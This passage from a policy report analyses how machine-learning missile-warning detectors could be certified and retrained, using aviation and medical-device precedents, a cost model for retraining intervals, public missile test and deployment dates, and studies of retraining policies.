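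EASA has also proposed extending its technical guidance to more autonomous systems and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the agency's current phase of work runs until 2027.

Two industry standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, formed a joint working group on AI that is writing a common standard for building and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. The standard would let a developer prepare much of the same evidence for European and US regulators.

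Retraining a frozen model creates a new version that needs its own approval. Under ordinary aviation rules, the developer classifies a design change as minor or major, depending mainly on whether it could appreciably affect airworthiness. An approved design company can usually approve a minor change itself, but a major change normally needs the regulator's approval. A retrained model whose errors could endanger an aircraft would probably count as a major change.

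The developer would then have to show that the new data cover the model's operational design domain, the conditions in which operators may use it. The developer would also have to test the model on separate data, confirm that the installed version matches the tested one, and monitor it in service. For a missile detector, the domain might specify the satellites, the weather and the kinds of missile. Retraining on more examples of a kind already included would leave the domain unchanged, but adding a new kind could extend it and require a wider review.

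EASA applies a similar principle to the AI tools that aviation organisations use. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, it argues that a tool may need no approval if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without checking it, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. A warning programme might use such a tool to label recordings for retraining. If analysts did not check the labels, errors in them could train the detector to ignore real launches, so the tool would need strict testing too.

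Fibresolve is frozen between releases, like the models used in aviation. The main difference is that IMVARIA can release a planned change itself once it passes the agreed tests, whereas an aircraft developer normally has to go back to the regulator for a major change.

### A change plan for a missile detector

US Strategic Command could approve a plan together with a detector and let a configuration control board check that each retrained version followed it. The plan might include these rules:

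| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Add new ballistic missiles whose burn time and brightness fall within set ranges |
| Architecture | Keep the network the same, except for one new output per missile |
| Test set | An independent organisation keeps it sealed and adds new launches every year |
| Older missiles | No negative flips on the sealed recordings |
| New missile | Meet a minimum detection rate on launches that engineers did not use for training |
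| False reports | No more than the certified baseline over a year of recorded background |
| Live trial | Two months of shadow running beside the certified baseline |
| Rollback | Return automatically to the old version if the new one crashes or responds too slowly |

The live trial and final decision for the GEO-1 satellite took about five months. With an approved plan, Strategic Command would not have to decide on each version separately, so the same steps might take little more than the two-month trial.

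Banning negative flips can block a version that rarely causes them. If the test set contained 600 launches of older missiles and the new version caused no flips, testers could be 95 percent confident that its true flip rate was below 0.5 percent. But a version with a true rate of only 0.1 percent would still have a 45 percent chance of causing at least one flip and failing. The plan should send a version that fails to full review instead of rejecting it, because going without an update for the new missile might be more dangerous than the flip.

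A clean result would also be weak evidence about rare missiles. If only 30 of the 600 launches involved a particular type, the flip rate for that type could still be as high as 9.5 percent. Strategic Command should require a full review for important missiles with few recordings.

During an attack, a computer can safely roll back to the old version if the new one crashes. But if it also rolled back whenever the two versions disagreed, it might remove correct warnings of the new missile just when leaders needed them. Both versions should therefore keep running, and the crew should see any launch that only one of them reports. Rollback should never delete a warning the new version has already issued.

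Some changes should always need full review:

- a new sensor, or a change in how software processes its data
- a different reporting threshold
- a missile outside the approved ranges, such as a hypersonic glide vehicle
- removing a missile type
- training on a new missile with only simulated examples
- moving a detector from theatre to strategic warning
- changing the software that combines infrared and radar reports
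- changing the plan, its pass marks or the rules for the test set

Missiles outside the approved ranges are the hardest problem. A modified version of an old missile would probably qualify for the faster process, while a radically new weapon would not, even though the existing detector would be more likely to miss the new weapon. Wider ranges would cover more unexpected missiles, but Strategic Command would then be approving changes that nobody could describe well in advance. A plan would still help indirectly with unusual weapons, because testers would spend less time on routine updates and have more time for those weapons.

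### Whether the idea would work for missile warning

Medical companies can often find out whether their software was right. Doctors had surgical tissue from 94.7 percent of the patients in Fibresolve's test set, and they could follow patients over time. A strategic missile detector might spend its whole service life without an attack to detect.

An error by Fibresolve also does limited harm, because it affects one patient and specialists consider the result alongside other tests. The FDA relied on that safeguard when it authorised the device despite a high rate of false positives. A false warning of nuclear attack could endanger millions of people, and officers would have only minutes to review it.

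A warning programme has no labels for a mass attack, but its labels for ordinary launches may be more reliable than a hospital's labels for lung disease. Analysts can often confirm a missile test or space launch from radar data or a public announcement. The FDA was less certain about the diagnoses in Fibresolve's test set because medical guidelines had changed since doctors made those diagnoses.

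In missile warning, an adversary can also react to the plan. If an adversary learned the approved ranges, it could build a missile just outside them and force a slower review. It could also alter the plumes of a few test missiles to mislead the engineers who collect training data. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of each medical plan, but a warning plan would have to stay largely secret, so fewer people could spot its mistakes.

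Supporters could reply that a change plan regulates how the software is updated, so it needs less data on outcomes. Inspectors can confirm that the architecture is unchanged, that developers have not seen the test set and that failed versions stay out of service, all without recordings of a real attack. A full review of each version would lack those recordings too. The argument is strong for routine updates, because a plan could require most of the same tests and would mainly remove the wait for another decision.

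But the method itself needs evidence, because engineers might follow every rule and still produce bad detectors if the sealed launches differed too much from future ones. In missile warning, the first clear sign of a bad method might be a missed attack, whereas a medical regulator can look at what happened to patients after an update and change the rules for the next one.

Engineers could get some of this evidence by rehearsing the plan on past missiles. They would train a detector on data that excludes one known missile, then update it using only that missile's earliest recorded launches, as if an adversary had just fielded the missile. If the updated detector passed the plan's tests, they would check how well it handled the missile's later launches.

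With 20 types of missile, they could repeat this 20 times. If the updated detector worked well every time, they could be 95 percent confident that the method fails for fewer than about 14 percent of new missiles, assuming that the rehearsals are independent and that future missiles are no harder than past ones. That result is too weak to justify skipping the live trial, but the rehearsals would expose a plan that often approved bad updates. Strategic Command could then try the plan in theatre warning, where crews see enough launches to find out within months whether the updates work.

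## A worked example: how often to retrain a launch detector

Even with an approved change plan, Strategic Command would have to decide how often to retrain the detector under it. A simple model can weigh the benefit of fresh data against the burden of certification to find the best interval in years. The inputs below are invented, so the results show how that interval changes with each input, not which interval the Space Force should choose.

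### The best interval

Suppose each update counts as *C* points of harm, where a point is an arbitrary unit. *C* covers both the work of certification and the risk that the new version introduces an error. An out-of-date detector also does harm, at a yearly rate that is zero when engineers freeze its training data and rises by *a* points every year after that. If *a* is 2, the rate is 2 points a year when the data is one year old and 6 points a year when it is three years old. Certification takes *L* years from the data freeze to entry into service, and a new version enters service every *T* years.

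A version's data are L years old when it enters service and L + T years old when the next version replaces it, so their average age in service is L + T/2. The yearly cost is therefore:

C/T + aT/2 + aL

With C = 4 and a = 2, the first two terms add up as follows:

| Years between releases (T) | Cost of updates (C/T) | Cost of waiting (aT/2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
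| 3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(2C/a). In this example, T is two years and the total is 4 + 2L points a year.

A programme doesn't need to hit this interval exactly. If it releases twice as often as it should, or half as often, the sum rises only from 4 to 5. Because of the square root, planners would have to misjudge C or a by a factor of four to be that far off.

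Faster certification lowers the total but doesn't change the best interval, because it makes every version's data fresher by the same amount. Cutting L from two years to one reduces the total from 8 points a year to 6, while the best interval stays at two years. If certification becomes less burdensome and C falls from 4 to 1, the best interval falls to one year and the total to 2 + 2L.

Skipping checks to save time may make updates riskier. Cutting L from a year to six months saves 1 point a year, but if skipping checks raises C from 4 to 6.25, the extra risk cancels that saving.

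L can also affect the interval if testers can examine only one version at a time. If certification takes slightly longer than the two years between planned releases, testers have to skip every second version because they are still testing the previous one. The real interval becomes four years, and a delay of a few weeks adds a full point to the yearly cost.

Major releases of the SBIRS ground software came about 44 months apart. That would be the best interval if C were 6.7 times a, rather than twice a as in the example. The Air Force may have judged C to be that high, but budgets and contractors' delays probably affected the interval more.

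The formula also uses the same C for every release, although a release after a longer interval usually contains more changes, which can interact. If C were 3 + T²/4, it would still be 4 points for a two-year release, but the best interval would fall to about 19 months. This somewhat supports the argument that small, frequent releases are safer.

### How much warning flight tests give

Countries usually test a missile before they deploy it, and each test gives engineers data for retraining. Suppose a missile first flies D years before deployment. In the worst case, the flight comes just after a data freeze, so engineers can't use the recording until the next freeze, T years later. The retrained detector then takes another L years to enter service. A regular schedule therefore puts the retrained detector in service by the time the missile is deployed if T + L is at most D. With releases every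 two years and a year of certification, the first flight has to come at least three years before deployment.

These are the public dates for five recent missiles:

| Missile | Country | First known flight | Deployment or first use | Warning (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JL-3 | China | November 2018 | On submarines by 2024 | Up to about 6 years |
| Sarmat | Russia | 20 April 2022 | Probably in a silo by 6 June 2026 | About 4.1 years |
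| Oreshnik | Russia | 21 November 2024 | 21 November 2024, in combat | None |
| DF-27 | China | Reported in February 2023 | Probably fielded in 2022 | None in public |
| New hypersonic missile | North Korea | 3 October 2026 | None known by early December 2026 | Not yet known |

Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile, gave plenty of warning because its development went badly. Russia had planned to introduce it in 2018, but none was on duty by March 2026, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Launches updates* (2026) lists two ejection tests, in December 2017 and March 2018, before the first full-range flight. Vehicles parked around a Siberian silo suggest that crews had loaded a missile, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis reported by Shoaib (2026)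 in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*. After a test in May 2026, the commander of Russia's missile forces told President Putin that the first regiment could be in place by the end of the year, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026).

The four years of warning produced little data. The May test was only Sarmat's second confirmed success, after at least three failures, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*. A detector that caught both successful flights could still miss up to 78 percent of Sarmat launches, at the 95 percent confidence level. If engineers had frozen their data between the two flights, they would have had one full flight for training and none for testing. The condition T + L ≤ D is a minimum, because D should start only when engineers have enough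 recordings.

Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile, had no known flight before Russia used it to attack the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, which Putin called a successful "test under battle conditions", according to Janes. Russia deployed the missile to Belarus in December 2025 and fired it at Ukraine again on 9 January 2026, according to CSIS's *Oreshnik*. On the example's schedule, a detector trained on the first strike would have entered service between November 2025 and November 2027, with about a 7 percent chance of being ready for the second strike.

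Older recordings might have helped, since Oreshnik is probably a modified RS-26, which Russia had already tested at full payload over more than 2,000 kilometres, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*. But some analysts think Russia removed one of the RS-26's stages, which could cause errors in a classifier that relies on staging. CSIS notes that Ukrainian officials at first took the weapon for an intercontinental missile. Nothing public suggests that software caused their mistake, but a detector trained only on the RS-26 might have made the same mistake.

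The dates for the Chinese missiles are less certain. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), the Chinese navy reportedly first tested the JL-3 in November 2018, and the Pentagon's 2024 report said that submarines were probably receiving it as they came in for maintenance. If the first submarine received it before late 2021, there were less than the required three years between the first test and deployment.

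Public sources date the DF-27's fielding before a reported developmental flight. US intelligence judged in February 2023 that China had probably fielded the missile in 2022, and reported a developmental flight of a glide vehicle for it in the same month. A Chinese military source said the missile entered service in 2019. China almost certainly flew the missile before fielding it, and American satellites may well have recorded those flights.

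North Korea's new missile flew about 1,000 kilometres, according to state media reports cited in *North Korea says hypersonic missile flew 1,000km, exceeding Seoul, Tokyo reports* (Kim, 2026). State media called the launch a "firing drill". In *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses*, Panda (2026) considers the missile the country's most significant new strategic system since an intercontinental missile it revealed in 2025. If North Korea deploys the new missile before October 2029, the retraining schedule in this example could leave a gap.

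A missile type can also be launched from a new place without further tests. Russia fired North Korean Hwasong-11 missiles into Ukraine on 30 December 2023, according to Kristensen and colleagues. A detector that used launch location to help identify the missile type might have ruled out the Hwasong-11.

Closing every gap does not always minimize the total loss. Suppose all missiles give the same warning and do no harm until they are deployed. If D is at least L, the best interval becomes √(2C/a + (D − L)²). With three years' warning and a year of certification, that is about 2.8 years, with a loss of 1.7 points a year. Releases every two years would leave no gap but lose 2 points a year. Strategic Command might accept the extra 0.3 points to avoid up to ten months without a suitable detector. In this version of the model, faster certification lengthens the best interval, because engineers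 can wait longer before retraining and still be ready in time.

### Five ways of updating compared

The same numbers can be used to compare five ways of updating, with C = 4, a = 2 and L = 1 unless stated otherwise.

A frozen version stays in service for ten years without retraining. With T = 10, the basic formula gives a penalty of 0.4 + 10 + 2 = 12.4 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for a fixed schedule with releases every two years.

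With event-triggered updates, engineers retrain only when a new missile appears. Suppose this happens every two years, and each new missile adds 4 points of harm a year until the detector can recognise it. That gives the same average growth in harm as before. If analysts need three months to notice the missile and start an update, and certification takes a year, each missile adds 4 × 1.25 = 5 points of harm. Adding 4 points for the update and dividing by two years gives 4.5 points a year. This is less than under the fixed schedule because engineers can use the recording without waiting for the next planned freeze.

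New missile classes can be added under a pre-approved change plan like those for medical devices. In this example, missiles within the plan's limits cause three quarters of the growth in harm, and each round of additions takes six months and carries a loss of 1 point. These rounds are best done about every 14 months, for a total loss of 2.5 points a year. The other missiles need a full review, best done every four years, which adds another 2.5 points a year and brings the total to 5. This total is slightly too high, because a full review would also refresh the data on the missiles within the plan.

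When non-critical parts, such as archives and labelling tools, are updated separately, the detector stays on a fixed schedule but each release contains less to certify. If this reduces the burden of a release from 4 points to 3, the yearly total is 5.5 points.

The table shows how these costs change when one assumption changes at a time. Programmes with regular releases adjust their release intervals to each changed assumption, but the frozen version always lasts ten years.

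| Update model | Starting numbers | Every update costs four times as much | A new missile every six months, each a quarter as harmful | Full certification takes three years | Plan covers only a quarter of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | 12.4 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 16.4 | 12.4 |
| Fixed schedule | 6.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Event-triggered update | 4.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
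| Pre-approved class addition | 5.0 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Separate updating of non-critical parts | 5.5 | 8.9 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

Event-triggered updating is cheapest with the starting numbers, but only if new missiles are rare and easy to notice. If analysts took a year to notice each one, it would cost as much as the fixed schedule. It is also expensive when new missiles appear close together. North Korea tested another new missile, apparently a short-range one with a hypersonic warhead, only 13 days before the October launch (Zwirko, 2026, *North Korea tested 'new' hypersonic missile on Sunday*). Engineers would sensibly cover both missiles in one update, but if they often delayed updates to wait for the next missile, the result would be close to a fixed schedule.

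The change plan does best when full certification is slow or expensive, since most updates avoid it. But its advantage depends on how well the people who write it predict future missiles. If the plan covers less than about 40 percent of the growth in harm, the fixed schedule is cheaper.

The frozen version never comes first in the table. It is a fixed schedule with a ten-year interval, so it can be best only if √(2C/a) is at least ten. With a = 2, C would have to be at least 100 points per update.

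A programme could also combine these approaches. If new missiles triggered the updates and three quarters of them qualified for the plan, the yearly total would be about 2.6 points, much lower than for any single approach. Each missile within the plan would add 1 point for the update and 3 for nine months of harm, and each of the others would add 9 points in total.

### What research on retraining has found

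Experiments on other kinds of data cast doubt on the low cost of event-triggered updates. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared three policies in 3,933 simulated runs with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each new model took over. One policy retrained on a fixed schedule, a second when recent errors passed a threshold, and a third when a statistical test called ADWIN detected a change in the error rate. These are the average accuracies on artificial data after a change, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings:

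| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN test | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule clearly did better than both triggers when the change was abrupt or gradual. It did worse than both when the data kept switching between two patterns, but that difference could be due to chance. The error threshold often reacted to random noise and used up its retrainings before the real change came. ADWIN usually failed to detect gradual change.

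Both triggers relied on the model's errors, which Dasari's simulation revealed immediately after each prediction. Missile warning crews may never learn that a detector missed a launch, so a trigger based on errors would probably work even worse for them. A new missile seen in a flight test or an intelligence report would be a better trigger. The worked example assumes that analysts always recognise such a missile and never start an unnecessary update, which is too optimistic.

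Dasari also confirmed that it is dangerous to let the delay exceed the interval. In one setting, retraining and deployment took 520 time steps, but a new model was due every 500. The programme could work on only one model at a time, so it skipped every second retraining and made about ten models instead of 20. Otherwise, the longer delay lowered the fixed schedule's accuracy by less than one percentage point after abrupt or gradual changes. Delay matters more in the worked example because new types of missile keep appearing, whereas each of those runs had only one lasting change.

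Models that learned from every new example did about equally well under all the policies, even with no full retraining. These were simple linear classifiers with immediate feedback, and a certified missile detector couldn't learn this way because it has to stay frozen.

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) found that triggers can beat a schedule if they weigh retraining against errors. They tested several policies on seven datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs. The policies included versions of CARA, a 2024 method that estimates the harm from keeping an old model. On six of the seven datasets, CARA had a lower total cost when it retrained after estimated performance fell below a threshold than when it retrained on a fixed schedule. CARA chose that threshold by weighing retraining against errors in past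 data, while Dasari's triggers only checked for a change in errors. That may explain much of the disagreement, although the two studies also used different data and measures of success.

Regol and colleagues' method forecasts how accurate the current model and possible replacements will be, then keeps the model or retrains, whichever costs less. It beat every other practical method on six of seven datasets and came a close second to CARA on the seventh. On the electricity data, a planner with perfect knowledge of the future would have retrained 5.6 times on average when retraining was cheap and never when it cost nine times as much. The new method retrained 2.5 times in the first case and 0.1 times in the second. ADWIN retrained equally often in both because it does not factor in cost.

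Their analysis also gives a limit that, like the interval formula, contains a square root. With n possible dates for retraining, the best plan uses at most n − √(c/g) of them, where c is the cost of retraining relative to errors and g is the most that data one step fresher can improve performance. If n is 10, c is 1 and g is 0.04, the limit is five. The limit does not determine when to retrain, but both results imply fewer updates when each costs more or helps less.

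Forecasting would be harder for missile warning. Regol and colleagues normally gave their method seven earlier rounds of data and models to learn from. At the pace of the major SBIRS releases, collecting seven rounds would take more than 20 years.

*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) gives a simpler rule for a single decision, under which retraining is worthwhile when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the loss from retraining. If the model is either stale or not, this means retraining when the probability that it is stale exceeds c/(c + w), where c is the loss from an unnecessary update and w is the loss from waiting with a stale model. If these are 4 and 12 points, the threshold is 25 percent, so an intelligence report could justify starting an update even if it was probably wrong. But the rule covers only one period ahead, and a warning programme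 whose certification takes a year would have to decide well before the harm began.

Updates can be spaced unevenly. *The Challenger* (2025), a study of when new data sources justify switching models, compares equal intervals with intervals that grow by a constant factor. Over eight years, yearly retraining takes eight updates, while retraining after one, two, four and eight years takes four. Growing intervals might suit a newly launched satellite, because engineers learn the most about its background from its first recordings. They would work badly if missiles changed, since a missile that appeared in the fifth year wouldn't be included in retraining until the eighth.

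### What the model leaves out

The military may have had more warning of some missiles than the table's dates show, because American satellites can record flights that no government announces. Public information about Russia is getting worse. Russia stopped sharing data under the New START arms control treaty after September 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia is believed to have tested a new missile called Yars-M, but they could not establish whether planned flights of another, Osina-RV, took place in 2021 and 2022.

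Even official announcements can conflict. In December 2025 Putin said Oreshnik would begin combat duty before the end of the year, while the chief of the General Staff said Russia had already equipped a brigade with it, according to Euronews (2025). Outsiders who estimated D from such statements could be wrong by months.

An adversary could also exploit the schedule. The basic formula assumes that missiles appear at random times, so the average wait for the next data freeze is half an interval. An adversary who knew the freeze dates could delay a missile's first flight until just after one, so that the recording waited a full interval. The term aT/2 would become aT, and the loss from a two-year schedule would rise from 6 points a year to 8. The best interval would then be about 17 months, but this would reduce the loss only to 7.7 points. Keeping the freeze dates secret, varying them, and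 allowing early retraining after an unexpected test would make this tactic harder. No schedule would help against an adversary who used a missile without testing it first, as Russia seems to have done with Oreshnik.

C is the hardest number to choose because it includes the risk of a false nuclear alarm. Suppose testing an update adds 3 points to C, and the update has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm that leads to nuclear war. If the war counts as 100,000 points of harm, the risk adds 1 point, so C is 4 and the best interval is two years. If the war counts as 10 million points, the risk adds 100, so C is 103 and the best interval is about ten years. Nobody has a good way to choose between these figures, or to measure a 1 in 100,000 chance.

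But an outdated detector could also contribute to a nuclear war, for example by mistaking a new research rocket for an attack or by missing a real one. If planners count a war as a hundred times worse, they should apply that to both C and a. If nuclear risk made up nearly all of both, both would rise a hundredfold and the best interval would stay the same. The interval depends only on the ratio of C to a, so planners don't have to estimate how bad the disaster would be, but they do need to judge whether a new version or an old one is more likely to cause it, and by how much.

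That ratio is still hard to estimate. Regol and colleagues say the relative cost of retraining can be very difficult to determine, though their method still worked well with somewhat inaccurate values. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) warns that such calculations are less useful when people cannot estimate the costs or do not agree on them, but notes that the calculations can still make the disagreement explicit. Under the interval formula, an official who wants a new detector every year is treating C as half of a, while one who prefers every ten years is treating it as 50 times a. The two could then discuss why their estimates of the ratio differ by a factor of 100.
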